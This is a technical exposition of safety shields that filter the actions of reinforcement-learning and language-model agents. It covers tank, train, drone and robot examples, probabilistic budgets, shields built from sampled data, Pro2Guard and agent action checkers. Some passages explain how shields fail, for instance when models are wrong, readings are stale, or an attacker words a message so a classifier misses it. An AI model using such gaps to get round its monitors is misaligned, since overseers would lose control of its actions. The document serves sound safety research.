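The shield must start in a state from which it can guarantee safety. If someone switches it on when the tank holds 98 litres and the valve has been open for two seconds, the tank is already in a dead end, even though the model is correct. The same can happen when someone replaces the model during operation, because the current state may lie outside the new model's winning region.

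*Transitions.* Suppose a new pump delivers up to 2.5 litres a second, but the model still has a maximum of 2. The tank holds exactly 93 litres, the highest level at which the shield permits the valve to open, and nobody draws any water:

| Time since opening | Highest level in the model | Real level |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 93 litres | 93 litres |
| 1 second | 95 litres | 95.5 litres |
| 2 seconds | 97 litres | 98 litres |
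| 3 seconds | 99 litres | 100.5 litres |

The tank overflows just before the three-second rule allows the valve to close. Every calculation in the shield was right for the old pump.

This mistake could go unnoticed for a long time, because the tank overflows only if the valve opens between 92.5 and 93 litres and hardly anyone uses hot water during the next three seconds. If the outflow is at least half a litre a second, the level never rises faster than the model allows. A pump that delivers 2.3 litres a second would also make the model false, but the tank would reach only 99.9 litres because the original labels leave a margin below the rim. The fact that a tank has never overflowed is therefore weak evidence that its model is conservative.

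Correcting the figure makes the shield stricter than it needs to be. With the rounded sensor, a flow of 2.5 litres can raise the reading by 3 in a second, so the new model has to allow for a rise of 9 in three seconds. The shield then permits opening only at 90 litres or less. The real tank could start at 92 and reach only 99.5, but the model doesn't track fractions, so it adds up three worst cases that can't all occur together.

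*Labels.* The model must correctly label which states are safe. Suppose a plumber fits a tank that holds 95 litres and changes nothing else. The shield still keeps the level at or below 99 litres, as designed, so the tank overflows at 95. The model's flow rates are right, but it labels some unsafe states as safe. A checker for an airline agent would fail in the same way if it compared only the last four digits of a payment card. It would label a refund to a stranger's card with the same four digits as "original payment method".

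The action carried out must be the one the shield checked. This fails if the shield signals the valve to close at 98 litres, but the valve jams and stays open. In software, it can fail if a script changes a call's arguments after the check. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) includes a related requirement in its definition of feedback refinement: every action that the model offers in a state must also be available in the real one. Otherwise the shield may rely on a safe action that isn't actually available.

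An engineer can instead model the jam in the transitions, by letting the valve stay open after the command to close. But if the model puts no limit on how long a jam lasts, no controller can prevent an overflow and the winning region is empty. The engineer then has to find out how long jams last, install a second valve, or accept that the guarantee doesn't cover jams.

### After the environment has left the model

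In the construction by Alshiekh and colleagues, behaviour outside the model leads to a paradise state, where the controller wins. Without this rule, the environment player could always win by producing impossible observations, and no shield would exist.

When the level rises from 93 to 95.5 litres in one second, the game enters the paradise state, which it never leaves. Every action there leads back into the winning region, so the shield permits every action from then on. This is consistent with the correctness proof by Alshiekh and colleagues, which shows only that a constraint cannot be violated before the environment has departed from the model. A shield built this way stops protecting the tank two seconds before the overflow, and a harmless deviation at 50 litres would also disable it completely.

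A shield that rereads the level and the valve's timer each second can tolerate many deviations from the model. Suppose the new pump raises the level from 50 to 52.5 litres in the first second. The model doesn't allow this, but the new reading, 53, is still well inside the winning region, so the induction can restart from there. The restart fails near the limit. With a reading of 96 and the valve open for one second, the tank is outside the winning region and the shield has no permitted action.

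One design thus permits everything, while the other permits nothing. Both need a way to detect that the model has failed and a fallback chosen in advance. For the tank, the fallback can be to close the valve immediately.

Some environments have no such easy solution. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a pump in a mine. The pump must run after the water gets high, and must be off after methane appears, because it could ignite the gas. For simplicity, the model assumes that high water and methane never occur together. If they do, the rules require the pump to be both on and off.

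Georgescu and colleagues write such specifications as an implication, in which the system must keep the guarantees if the environment keeps to the assumptions. In logic, an implication is true whenever its condition is false. So once water and methane appear together, which breaks the assumptions, the pump satisfies the full specification whether it runs or not, and the shield's behaviour is undefined. The shield can give a useful answer in this case only if someone has decided beforehand whether flooding or an explosion is worse.

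### Which guarantees carry over

The transfer proof covers requirements of the form "this never happens". People often want more from a shielded agent, and the same model may not support it:

| Guarantee | Does it carry over from a conservative abstraction? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| The tank never overflows | Yes | The start, labels and execution premises |
| The controller forces the robot to its goal, whatever the modelled environment does | Yes | A real system that never gets stuck |
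| The robot can still reach its goal | No | A route that exists in reality as well as in the model |
| A violation has an exact probability of 0.1% | No | The same probabilities for all real states that share a model state |
| No safe agent could earn a higher reward | No | A model that doesn't hide differences the best agent would use |

If an agent can keep a result possible in a conservative model but can't force it, the result may still be impossible in the real environment. Suppose a robot has to reach a charger behind a door, and the model allows the door to be either open or closed at each step. If the real door is welded shut, the model is still conservative because it allows the door to stay closed, but it contains a route to the charger that doesn't exist in the building.

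The model also allows the door to stay closed forever, so no controller can guarantee in the model that the robot reaches its goal, even if the real door opens every minute. To prove that the robot gets through, an engineer has to assume that the door will always open again. Georgescu and colleagues include such assumptions in their specifications. If the assumptions hold, their shield keeps the goals achievable from every state the agent visits. It doesn't make the agent pursue them, so an agent can stand still next to an open door without breaking a rule.

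When a controller guarantees a result against everything the model allows, the result also holds in the real environment, because the controller is prepared for everything that environment can do. Reissig and colleagues prove this for any property of single traces, including "the robot eventually reaches the charger". Requirements other than safety therefore also survive simplification of the model, but safety needs the least from the environment.

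Exact probabilities don't carry over because a conservative abstraction describes what can happen, not how often. Suppose the rounded sensor reads 93 with the valve open, the inflow is equally likely to be anywhere between 1 and 2 litres a second, and nobody draws water. If the tank holds 92.1 litres, the next reading is 94 with a probability of 90%. If it holds exactly 93 litres, the next reading is almost certainly 95. The probability of reading 94 after 93 therefore depends on the exact amount of water, so no model that uses only the rounded readings can represent it correctly.

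*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a stricter definition of abstraction. Real states that share a model state must have the same labels, the same available actions and the same set of possible probabilities for the next model state. A model may give a set of probabilities for each step instead of one value, as when engineers estimate them from data. The rounded tank model does not meet these conditions, although it is conservative.

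Under this definition, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that a shield computed on the simplified model is *sound* for the real system. If the agent chooses only actions, or random mixtures of actions, that the shield allows, the probability of a violation stays at or below a chosen limit $p$. This holds no matter which probabilities in the sets are the true ones.

Getting nearly the best reward also requires that every history of model states and actions correspond to at most one real history. In an invented example where this fails, a delivery drone can take a shortcut with a 2% risk of a crash, and the limit $p$ is 1%. On half of its trips, a bonus parcel waits at the end of the shortcut. The drone can see the parcel, but the shield's model leaves it out because parcels don't cause crashes. An agent that takes the shortcut only when there is a parcel crashes on 1% of its trips, which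 is within the limit.

The shield still restricts this agent. On a trip with a parcel, the agent always takes the shortcut, at a 2% risk, and nothing in the model shows that it will be more careful on other trips. The shield therefore lets it take the shortcut with a probability of at most one half, so it collects about half as many parcels. The simplified model is sound, but using it reduces the agent's reward.

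If the condition does hold, Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can limit the loss. Their shield uses an upper bound on the risk in each state. Let $d$ be the largest gap between this bound and the true worst-case risk in the model, and let $g>0$ be the difference between $p$ and the bound at the start. If no single reward exceeds $Z$ in size and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, the best shielded agent earns at most

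$$\frac{2Z}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{d}{d+g}$$

less than the best safe agent. With $d=0.001$, $g=0.009$, $Z=1$ and $\gamma=0.99$, the limit is 20, on a scale where returns range from −100 to 100. With an exact bound, $d$ is zero and so is the loss.

The condition holds automatically if $f$ is the identity, meaning the model leaves nothing out. But most shields are practical only because their models omit a lot, so the soundness result seems more useful in practice than the result about reward.

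### Compatible environments

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, turn these premises into a formal definition that an engineer can check item by item. One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point on the track. At each decision, the agent can brake or accelerate. Let $x$ be the train's position, $v$ its speed, $e$ the stopping point, $A$ and $B$ the rates of acceleration and braking, and $T$ the longest time between decisions. The shield permits acceleration only if

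$$x+vT+\tfrac{1}{2}AT^2+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\le e$$

The terms after $x$ give the distance the train covers while accelerating for $T$ seconds and the distance it then needs to stop. At 40 metres a second, with $A=0.5$, $B=1$ and $T=1$, the train needs 860.4 metres of free track.

A *compatible environment* is a real environment together with everything that links it to the shield's model. This includes a map from real states to model states and another from real actions to model actions. It also includes a reverse map for actions, because the shield chooses its fallback from the model's actions, and a choice such as "brake" must be translated into a command for the real train. The definition also covers the true values of all constants and unknown quantities, and a description of what the sensors measure and when.

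These parts must meet two conditions. Whenever the train is in a state that satisfies the shield's assumptions and takes a permitted action, the model must allow every outcome that could really occur. The measurement errors must also match those declared in the specification, for example normally distributed noise of a given size.

Feng and colleagues prove that in a compatible environment, a train that starts in a suitable state stays safe forever with a probability of at least $1-\varepsilon$. The number $\varepsilon$ is a *safety budget*, typically around one in a million. It covers the risk that noisy measurements lead to a wrong estimate of an unknown quantity, such as how strongly the train responds to its controls. If the environment is incompatible, for example because the train's brakes are worn beyond the assumed range, the guarantee doesn't apply and the risk may be far higher.

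Their definition also covers models that change during a run. As the shield learns more about the unknown quantities, it may only become more permissive. New knowledge therefore never makes the shield reclassify a safe state as unsafe, and the start premise continues to hold during the run. The rule doesn't help if the shield learns that conditions are worse than the old model allowed for, such as weaker brakes, because that model was not conservative.

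### Errors that restrict the agent and errors that void the guarantee

Overestimating the train's brakes is more dangerous than underestimating them. Suppose the shield's model assumes a braking rate of 1 metre per second squared. If the real brakes achieve 1.2, the train could safely accelerate with 724 metres of free track, but the shield makes it wait for 861, so it arrives a little later than necessary. If the brakes achieve only 0.8, the shield still permits acceleration at 861 metres, and the train overshoots the stopping point by about 200 metres.

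In general, adding possible outcomes to the model or counting more states as unsafe can only remove actions from the shield's list, whereas leaving out a real outcome or counting an unsafe state as safe can void the guarantee. It therefore makes sense to include too many outcomes and unsafe states rather than too few. However, Georgescu and colleagues warn that a shield with a wrong model may block useful behaviour or keep the agent from reaching its goals. Someone will probably switch off the valve's shield if it is so strict that a hospital runs short of hot water.

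It can also be hard to tell which way a model should err to be cautious. A weaker pump is less likely to make the tank overflow, but it can let the tank run dry. Suppose the old pump wears out and sometimes delivers only half a litre a second. In the model, the level never falls while the valve is open, so the shield lets the tank drop to 1 litre before opening the valve. If people then draw a litre a second, the tank is empty two seconds later.

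A cautious engineer might therefore allow for any inflow between 0.5 and 2.5 litres a second. This model covers both the worn pump and the new one, but its winning region is empty. If people can draw a litre a second for as long as they like and the pump may deliver only half of that, the tank will run dry whatever the valve does. The algorithm correctly produces no shield, and the remedy is a better pump or a limit on the outflow.

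## Safety as a probability, and models estimated from data

Even with the worn pump, the tank may rarely run dry, because real households turn the tap off. An engineer who knows how often households use hot water can accept a weaker requirement, such as a probability of at most 1% that the tank runs dry on a given day. A shield for this requirement needs a model with probabilities, which usually have to come from data.

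### The risk of each action

In an MDP, the *risk* of a state is the probability of eventually breaking a constraint from there if the agent does its best to avoid it. Let $V(s)$ be this risk, with $V(s)=1$ if $s$ already breaks a constraint, and let $P(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ leads from $s$ to $s'$. In every other state,

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\qquad V(s)=\min_a Q(s,a)$$

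$Q(s,a)$ is the risk of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then acting as safely as possible. A model checker can compute these values by initially setting $V=0$ in every state that breaks no constraint, then applying the equations repeatedly. An ordinary shield permits an action only if its risk is zero.

Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield permits $a$ if

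$$\delta\,Q(s,a)\le V(s)$$

for a chosen $\delta$ between 0 and 1. With $\delta=0.5$, an action may carry up to twice the risk of the safest one. With $\delta=1$, only the safest actions remain, and with $\delta=0$ the shield blocks nothing. They chose a relative limit because every action may be dangerous in some states, and a fixed limit would then leave the agent with no action at all. One consequence is that if the safest action has no risk, any $\delta$ above zero blocks every action that has some.

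They tested the shield on Pac-Man and on a simulated warehouse robot. They estimated the probabilities by watching the other moving agents in small arenas and counting which way each one went. The shielded agents had fewer violations and performed better than unshielded ones. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, apply the same rule without computing the risks for every state in advance. While the agent is on its way to its next decision, their program computes the risks for the states the agent may soon reach, looking a limited number of steps ahead.

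### Small risks add up

A relative limit at each step doesn't limit the total risk. Suppose a delivery drone has to cross ten streets, and each crossing has a 1% chance of a crash if it's slow and 2% if it's fast. Crossing slowly every time is safest, with a total risk of $1-0.99^{10}$, or 9.6%. A shield with $\delta=0.5$ permits a fast crossing at every street, because crossing fast never more than doubles the remaining risk. Crossing fast every time gives a total risk of 18.3%. If the customer's limit is 12%, the drone can make two fast crossings (11.4%) but not three (12.3%), so whether a fast crossing is acceptable depends on how many the drone has already made.

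*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this dependence on history is unavoidable in general. It also proves that no shield can keep the total risk within a limit without interfering with some safe agents. For example, suppose the limit is 50%, and after a coin toss the agent chooses between a harmless action and one that certainly causes a violation. An agent that takes the harmful action only on heads has an acceptable risk of 50%, as does one that takes it only on tails. A shield that never interferes with either agent must permit the harmful action after both outcomes. It then also permits an agent that always causes a violation, because it sees how the coin fell but not what the agent would have done after the other outcome.

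Heck and colleagues therefore look for safe shields that cannot become more permissive without losing that safety. They build these shields from recorded histories, in advance or while the agent runs. In their experiments, the shields were significantly more permissive than other safe shields, but a permissive shield can require a large set of histories.

Some shields still don't account for the risk an agent has already taken, because leaving it out makes them easier to compute. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes one that limits only the risk over a fixed number of future steps. If no action meets the limit, the shield permits the safest action and any that are nearly as safe.

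### A budget that moves with the agent

Another solution is to make the agent plan its risks. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add the remaining risk to the state that the agent sees. The later robust version calls this number a *violation budget*. It starts at or below the overall limit $p$. With each action $a$, the agent also assigns a budget $v(s')$ to every possible next state. The shield accepts the choice if

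$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')\le y\qquad\text{and}\qquad v(s')\ge V(s')\ \text{for every } s'$$

where $y$ is the current budget. The first condition means that the budget cannot grow on average. The second means that the agent always has enough left to continue in the safest way.

For the drone, $y$ starts at 0.12. A crash uses up a budget of 1, so the drone has at most $(0.12-0.02)/0.98=0.102$ left after one fast crossing and 0.084 after two. The shield blocks a third because it would leave 0.065, which is less than the 0.068 risk of making the remaining seven crossings slowly, the safest way to finish.

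This works because the average budget never rises above its starting value, and every run with a violation ends with a budget of 1. If violations had a probability above $p$, the average would exceed $p$, which is impossible.

This doesn't contradict the coin-toss argument, because here the agent commits to a budget for each outcome before the toss. To take the harmful action on heads, it assigns a budget of 1 to heads and 0 to tails. If the coin lands tails, the shield enforces the budget of 0.

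*RECREG* (2026) uses a simpler scheme, with a separate risk limit $\varepsilon_t$ for each step and a safe backup policy. If the limits add up to at most $\varepsilon$ and the backup policy is safe enough from the start, the total risk is at most $\varepsilon$. For example, limits of 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on add up to 1%, but they allow almost no risk in the later steps of a long task. *ProSh* (2025) keeps a budget without being given a model. The agent learns to estimate each action's future cost, and the guarantee holds up to a small extra amount that depends on the estimate's error.

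### How errors in the probabilities accumulate

All these calculations use probabilities that may be slightly wrong. The usual measure of the error is the *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,\hat P)=\max_{A}\,|P(A)-\hat P(A)|=\tfrac12\sum_{s'}|P(s')-\hat P(s')|$$

Suppose this distance is at most $\eta$ for every state and action. Run the same agent in the real environment and in the model, starting from the same state. As long as the two runs agree, the agent chooses the same action in both. The next states can then be drawn jointly, each with its correct probability, so that they differ with a probability of at most $\eta$. Over $T$ steps, the probability that the runs ever separate is at most $T\eta$. If they don't separate, either both contain a violation or neither does. Therefore

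$$|\text{real risk over }T\text{ steps}-\text{risk in the model}|\le T\eta$$

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use this *coupling* argument to analyse how much reward their shield costs the agent.

With $\eta=0.001$ and $T=500$, the bound is 0.5. A model that is accurate to a tenth of a percentage point at every step may thus give an estimate of the whole run's risk that is off by up to 50 percentage points. The bound is only slightly loose. For example, if the model leaves out a motor failure with a probability of 0.1% at each step, it predicts no risk, while the real risk over 500 steps is $1-0.999^{500}$, or 39%.

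To get the bound down to 1% for 500 steps, $\eta$ would have to be 0.00002. Making the standard error that small takes about 2.5 million samples, even for a single outcome with a true probability of 0.1%.

*Approximate model-based shielding*, an earlier method that Goodall and Belardinelli applied to continuous environments in 2024, has this problem. It learns a model from experience and uses it to simulate many possible futures. If too many of them end in a violation, a safer backup policy takes over. Running more simulations gives a better estimate of the risk the model predicts, but doesn't reduce the model's error. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that shields on learned models generally have no guarantee for a finite amount of data.

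### The worst model that fits the data

Their own method keeps the uncertainty in the model. It has four steps.

For each state $s$ and action $a$, a simulator or an earlier log supplies $N$ samples of the next state. For example, a robot might try to go north from a certain cell 1,000 times and slip east on 20 of those attempts.

*Turn counts into intervals.* The obvious estimate of the slip probability is 2%. The method instead uses a *Clopper-Pearson interval*, which contains every probability under which the observed count would not be surprisingly high or low. If next state $s'$ occurred $k$ times and $0<k<N$, the ends of the interval are

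$$\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\big(\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k,\,N-k+1\big)\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Beta}^{-1}\!\big(1-\tfrac{\tau}{2};\,k+1,\,N-k\big)$$

where $\mathrm{Beta}^{-1}$ is the inverse of the beta distribution's cumulative function and $\tau$ is the probability that the interval misses the true value. With $\tau=0.05$, the slip probability lies between about 1.2% and 3.1%. If the model has $\psi$ transitions, all the intervals are right at once with a probability of at least $1-\psi\tau$.

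*Compute the worst-case risk.* The intervals define a *robust MDP*, which has a set $\mathcal P(s,a)$ of possible distributions for each state and action instead of one. An imagined adversary picks the worst distribution at each step. The program computes an upper bound $B(s)$ on the risk that satisfies

$$B(s)\ \ge\ \min_a\ \max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,B(s')$$

with $B(s)=1$ for violations. If $B$ exceeds $p$ at the start, the program can't build a shield from this bound.

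*Enforce a budget.* The shield applies the budget rule with $B$ in place of $V$ and the worst distribution in place of the known one:

$$\max_{\mu\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\le y$$

The agent may also mix actions at random, in which case the rule applies to the average over the mixture.

With a confidence of at least $1-\psi\tau$, the intervals estimated from the data contain the true probabilities. If they do, every agent that obeys the shield has a violation probability of at most $p$, both during and after training. With 95% confidence and $p=5\%$, there is up to a 5% chance that the whole shield is based on a wrong model, and collecting more runs with that shield doesn't reduce this chance. The samples must also come from the environment in which the agent will work, because intervals estimated in a simulator describe only the simulator's probabilities.

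### Transitions that never appear in the data

Suppose the robot went north 1,000 times and never fell down the nearby stairs. The upper end of the interval for a fall is then

$$1-\big(\tfrac{\tau}{2}\big)^{1/N}=1-0.025^{1/1000}\approx 0.0037$$

With a single interval, the upper end of 0.37% per step gives a probability of about 31% of at least one fall in 100 steps. An unknown grid with 225 states and 5 actions has 253,125 conceivable transitions. To be 95% confident about all of them, each interval needs an error level of about 2 in 10 million. This raises the upper end to 1.6% and the probability over 100 steps to 80%. A cautious shield would have to treat every cell as if a fall, or a jump to any other hazard, might happen next.

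More data lowers these figures but never brings them to zero. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues offer two ways to reach zero. An engineer can declare which transitions are possible, or assume a minimum probability $p_{\min}$ for every transition that exists. In the second case, the program adds up the lower ends of the intervals for all the next states it has seen. If the sum exceeds $1-p_{\min}$, the remaining probability is less than $p_{\min}$, so the program can rule out any other next state. With a single interval at $\tau=0.05$, 1,000 identical outcomes rule out any other next state with a probability above 0.37%. With $p_{\min}=0.1\%$, it takes about 3,700 identical outcomes to rule out all others.

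Both solutions again require an assumption about what can happen, as an ordinary shield does, and the samples can't confirm it. Suppose the tank's valve jams once in 10,000 operations. A test of 1,000 operations would miss this nine times out of ten, and with $p_{\min}=0.1\%$ the program could treat jams as impossible after a longer test. Shields are often meant to protect against such rare equipment failures, so the choice of $p_{\min}$ probably deserves more scrutiny than the number of samples.

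### Shields from samples, tested

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tried the method on three simulated environments, with two variants of each:

| Environment | What had to hold | Required probability |
|---|---|---|
| Media streaming | The agent uses the fast download at most 50 times in 100 steps | 50% |
| Media streaming, variant | A randomly changing danger level stays at 20 or below | 50% |
| 15×15 grid with bombs | The agent never enters a bomb cell | 50% |
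| Grid, variant | After a bomb, the agent reaches a medic within 10 steps and stays for another step | 99% |
| Pac-Man | Pac-Man never meets the ghost | 95% |
| Pac-Man on slippery ground | The same | 50% |

The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair and an overall confidence of 95%. Of the four shields compared, one used the true probabilities, one used point estimates (the observed frequencies), and two used intervals, one with the possible transitions known and the other with $p_{\min}$ known.

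The shields built on point estimates often missed the required probability at small and moderate sample sizes, although their agents earned high rewards. The interval shields met it whenever the program could build them. With few samples, the program sometimes failed to build one, most clearly on slippery ground, because the worst model in the intervals was too dangerous for any agent. The interval shields it did build from few samples were very strict. As the samples increased, their agents' rewards approached those earned under the shield built on the true probabilities.

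The measured safety figures are coarse because they come from only 15 test episodes in each of three training runs. An agent that failed in 3% of episodes would violate the 99% requirement but still have a one-in-four chance of completing all 45 without a failure. The proof is therefore better evidence that the interval shields are safe than the tests are, while the tests are enough to show that the point-estimate shields fail. The method also needs 20,000 samples per pair, or 22.5 million for the grid alone, which is feasible in a simulator but hardly on a physical robot that could be damaged in a fall.

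### Pro2Guard: a model of the agent's own habits

A language-model agent rarely comes with an MDP of its surroundings. *Pro2Guard* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) estimates a simpler model from records of what the agent did. It describes each moment by a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether a fork is in the microwave and whether the microwave is on, and counts how often one combination follows another. The result is a *Markov chain*, which has probabilities for the next state but no actions to choose from.

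In the Pro2Guard example, the agent moved from the starting state to one particular next state in 31 of 184 cases. From the starting state, the chain gives a 4% probability that a fork will end up in a running microwave. Once the fork is inside the microwave, the probability rises to 34%. With a limit of 5%, Pro2Guard intervenes at that point, before anyone switches the microwave on. It can stop the agent, ask the user, or tell the language model to reconsider.

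The choice of response affects both safety and task completion. With a limit of 10%, stopping the agent enforced safety on 93.6% of unsafe household tasks, but the agent completed 17.5% of tasks. Asking the model to reconsider lowered enforcement to 65.4% and raised completion to 80.4%. In simulated driving with a limit of 30%, Pro2Guard predicted every traffic violation and collision 0.8 to 38.7 seconds ahead. Each decision took 5 to 30 milliseconds.

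Wang, Sun and colleagues claim a *probably approximately correct* (PAC) guarantee for the estimated risk. Such guarantees have the form

$$\Pr\big(|\text{estimated risk}-\text{true risk}|\le\varepsilon\big)\ge 1-\alpha$$

where the outer probability is over the sampled traces, and smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\alpha$ require more of them. The traces must be independent and come from the same distribution of instructions and environments.

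The true risk in this formula is specific to one agent and one mix of tasks. Suppose 5% of the sampled tasks involve the microwave, and a fifth of those go wrong, so the overall risk is 1%. In a household where half the tasks involve the microwave, the risk is 10% with the same agent and kitchen. The sampling assumption also fails if an attacker picks the instructions. Changing the agent's language model can change the probabilities too, because they depend on how the agent acts as well as how the kitchen responds. A shield's guarantee doesn't depend on the agent's actions in this way.

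Averages can mislead even when nothing has changed. An agent told to heat a fork in the microwave starts in the same state as one told to clean the table, so both get the 4% estimate. Their estimates could differ only if the calculation included the instruction. Wang, Sun and colleagues also smooth the counts so that transitions missing from the data don't get a probability of zero. The standard method adds one to each count, so with four possible next states, an outcome never seen in 1,000 samples gets a probability of about 0.1%. This is a reasonable guess, but the data are also consistent with a probability as high as 0.37%.

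### Uncertain facts about what an agent has done

An action checker can also use probabilities. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that rely on facts from fallible tools. Suppose a rule forbids an agent to send confidential data to a supplier. A classifier gives file A a 90% probability of being confidential and file B a 20% probability. The agent runs A through a redaction tool that fails 10% of the time, merges the result with B and tries to e-mail it to the supplier.

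The merged file is confidential if B is, or if A is and the redaction failed. If the three facts are independent, the probability is

$$0.9\times0.1+0.2-(0.9\times0.1)\times0.2=0.272$$

But they may not be independent. The redaction may fail on exactly the kind of data that A contains, and when B is harmless. In the worst case, the probability is $\min(0.9,\,0.1)+0.2=0.3$. A checker that blocks e-mails at 30% would let this one through if it assumed independence. The gap can be much larger. If a second pass of a redaction tool with a 10% failure rate misses whatever the first one missed, the failure rate stays at 10%, whereas assuming independence gives 1%.

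Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore treat each fact's probability as known only within limits, and the relationships between facts as unknown unless someone supplies them. For a tool, the limit can come from a Clopper-Pearson interval on test data. Logical rules for each command, such as "a copy is confidential if the original is", connect the facts. The exact worst case is an optimisation over every combination of true and false facts, of which there are $2^n$ for $n$ facts. Their faster method keeps track only of single facts and pairs. They prove that its answer $R'$ is never below the exact worst case $R^*$:

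$$R^*\le R'$$

If $R'$ is below the permitted risk, the true risk is too, provided the input limits and the rules for the commands are right.

They tested this on 197 recorded command-line tasks and 377 tool-using runs, leaving out the larger ones because the exact answer required too much computation. Their method flagged every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the limit, with almost no false alarms, and took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. On the command-line tasks, a simulation that assumed independence caught only 60% to 70% of these actions. Assuming independence can also overestimate the risk. When all the input files were known to be positively correlated, about 40% of the simulation's blocks at the strictest limit were unnecessary.

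These tests measure how closely the fast method matches the exact calculation. They don't show how many real leaks it would prevent, because Solko-Breslin and colleagues generated the classifier and redaction probabilities at random. Their guarantee also assumes that an attacker can't influence how often the tools fail, which they leave to others to validate. Someone could break this assumption by wording a confidential message so that the classifier overlooks it.

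Long runs are also a problem here. If an agent merges 100 files, each with a 1% chance of being confidential, the chance that the result contains confidential data could be as high as 100%, because it could be that exactly one of the files is always confidential. A checker without information about how the files are related would have to assume this worst case and block the result.

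## Hidden, outdated and misread state

Even a shield with a perfect model of the tank can let it overflow if the shield has the wrong value for the tank's level. The transfer proof assumes that the shield applies the observation map to the real state at the moment of acting. In practice, a sensor may show only part of the state, a reading may be out of date when the action takes effect, or a learned model may extract facts incorrectly from text or images.

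### States that look the same

Suppose a delivery robot gets out of a lift on floor 1 or floor 2, and its camera image doesn't show which. The landings look identical, but the stairs are on the left on floor 1 and on the right on floor 2. The robot can also scan a sign with the floor number:

| Action | On floor 1 | On floor 2 | Safe on both? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Falls down the stairs | Reaches the corridor | No |
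| Turn right | Reaches the corridor | Falls down the stairs | No |
| Scan the sign | Reads "1" | Reads "2" | Yes |

The shield in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) keeps track of every state that fits the observations so far and permits an action only if it is safe from all of them. If a robot is unsure which floor it is on, a shield that checked actions only against the more likely floor would sometimes send it down the stairs.

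They model the surroundings as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent receives an observation instead of the state itself. The set of states that are still possible is the *belief support* $B$. After action $a$ and observation $z$, it becomes

$$B'=\{\,s' : P(s'\mid s,a)>0\text{ for some }s\in B,\ \text{and } z\text{ can occur in } s'\,\}$$

The update depends on which transitions and observations are possible, but not on how likely they are. When the robot leaves the lift, $B$ contains both floors, so the shield permits only the scan. If the sign reads "1", only floor 1 remains in $B$, and the shield also permits a right turn.

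Leaving the lift may be safe if the robot knows its floor but lead to a dead end if it doesn't. Suppose the landing has no sign and the robot can't stay there, because the closing lift door would hit it. Each floor has a safe turn, but neither turn is safe on both, so the robot should not have left the lift. Carr and colleagues avoid such dead ends by computing the winning region over belief supports instead of single states. The shield permits an action only if every belief support that may follow is also in the winning region.

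A robot that waits on the landing forever is safe but never delivers anything. Carr and colleagues therefore compute their shields for rules that also name a goal, and the shields keep the agent out of places from which it can't be certain of eventually reaching that goal. An agent that keeps trying all the permitted actions will then get there, though it may take a very long time.

The safety guarantee holds despite hidden state because the real state is always in $B$, which requires a conservative model. For goals, Carr and colleagues need a model with exactly the real transitions. Both results also assume that the model correctly specifies which observations each state can produce. If someone hung the sign for floor 2 on floor 1, the robot would scan it, $B$ would contain only floor 2, and the shield would permit a left turn into the stairs.

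Carr and colleagues tested the shields on six small grid tasks, such as reaching an exit without meeting a faster robot. With REINFORCE, a standard learning algorithm, unshielded agents caused an average of 3,153 violations per task during learning and 1,023 afterwards, with at most one per episode. Shielded agents caused none. Giving an unshielded agent the belief support as an extra input didn't make it safe.

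In the exit task, the agent can see only nearby cells but may scan the whole grid instead of moving. Once, when the shield had blocked two of its moves, the agent scanned, which reduced the number of places where the other robot might be. Observing again can therefore make more moves available as well as improve safety, if the agent has time. The main drawback is the computation required, since $n$ states have up to $2^n$ belief supports. The shields for these tasks took a few minutes at most to compute, but the exit task had only 4,232 states.

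### Readings that arrive late

Suppose the tank's level sensor is accurate but reports one second late. The valve has been open for several seconds and the latest reading is 97 litres, so the ordinary shield permits another second of filling. But the tank may already hold 99 litres and may reach 101 a second later.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) presents shields for a known maximum delay. Such a shield stores the actions taken since the last known state and accounts for every state they could have led to. It permits an action only if the agent can stay safe whichever of these states it is in, even though later observations will also be delayed.

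For the tank, this changes two of the four limits. With the valve open, the level may be up to 2 litres above a reading that is one second old, so the shield lets the valve stay open only at a reading of 95 litres or less, instead of 97. With the valve closed, the level may be 1 litre below the reading, so the shield lets the valve stay closed only at a reading of 3 litres or more, instead of 2. The limits for opening and closing the valve stay the same, because the level can't rise while the valve is closed or fall while it is open.

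Longer delays reduce an agent's performance and make its shield slower to compute. In a simulated grid world, a robot collected treasures while avoiding a child who chased it. Without a delay, it collected an average of 42.5 treasures in 2,000 steps, and the shield intervened about 91 times. With a delay of three steps, it collected 26.8, and the shield intervened 122 times. In a driving simulation, computing a shield to protect pedestrians from a car took 0.8 seconds without a delay and 119 seconds with a delay of three half-second steps.

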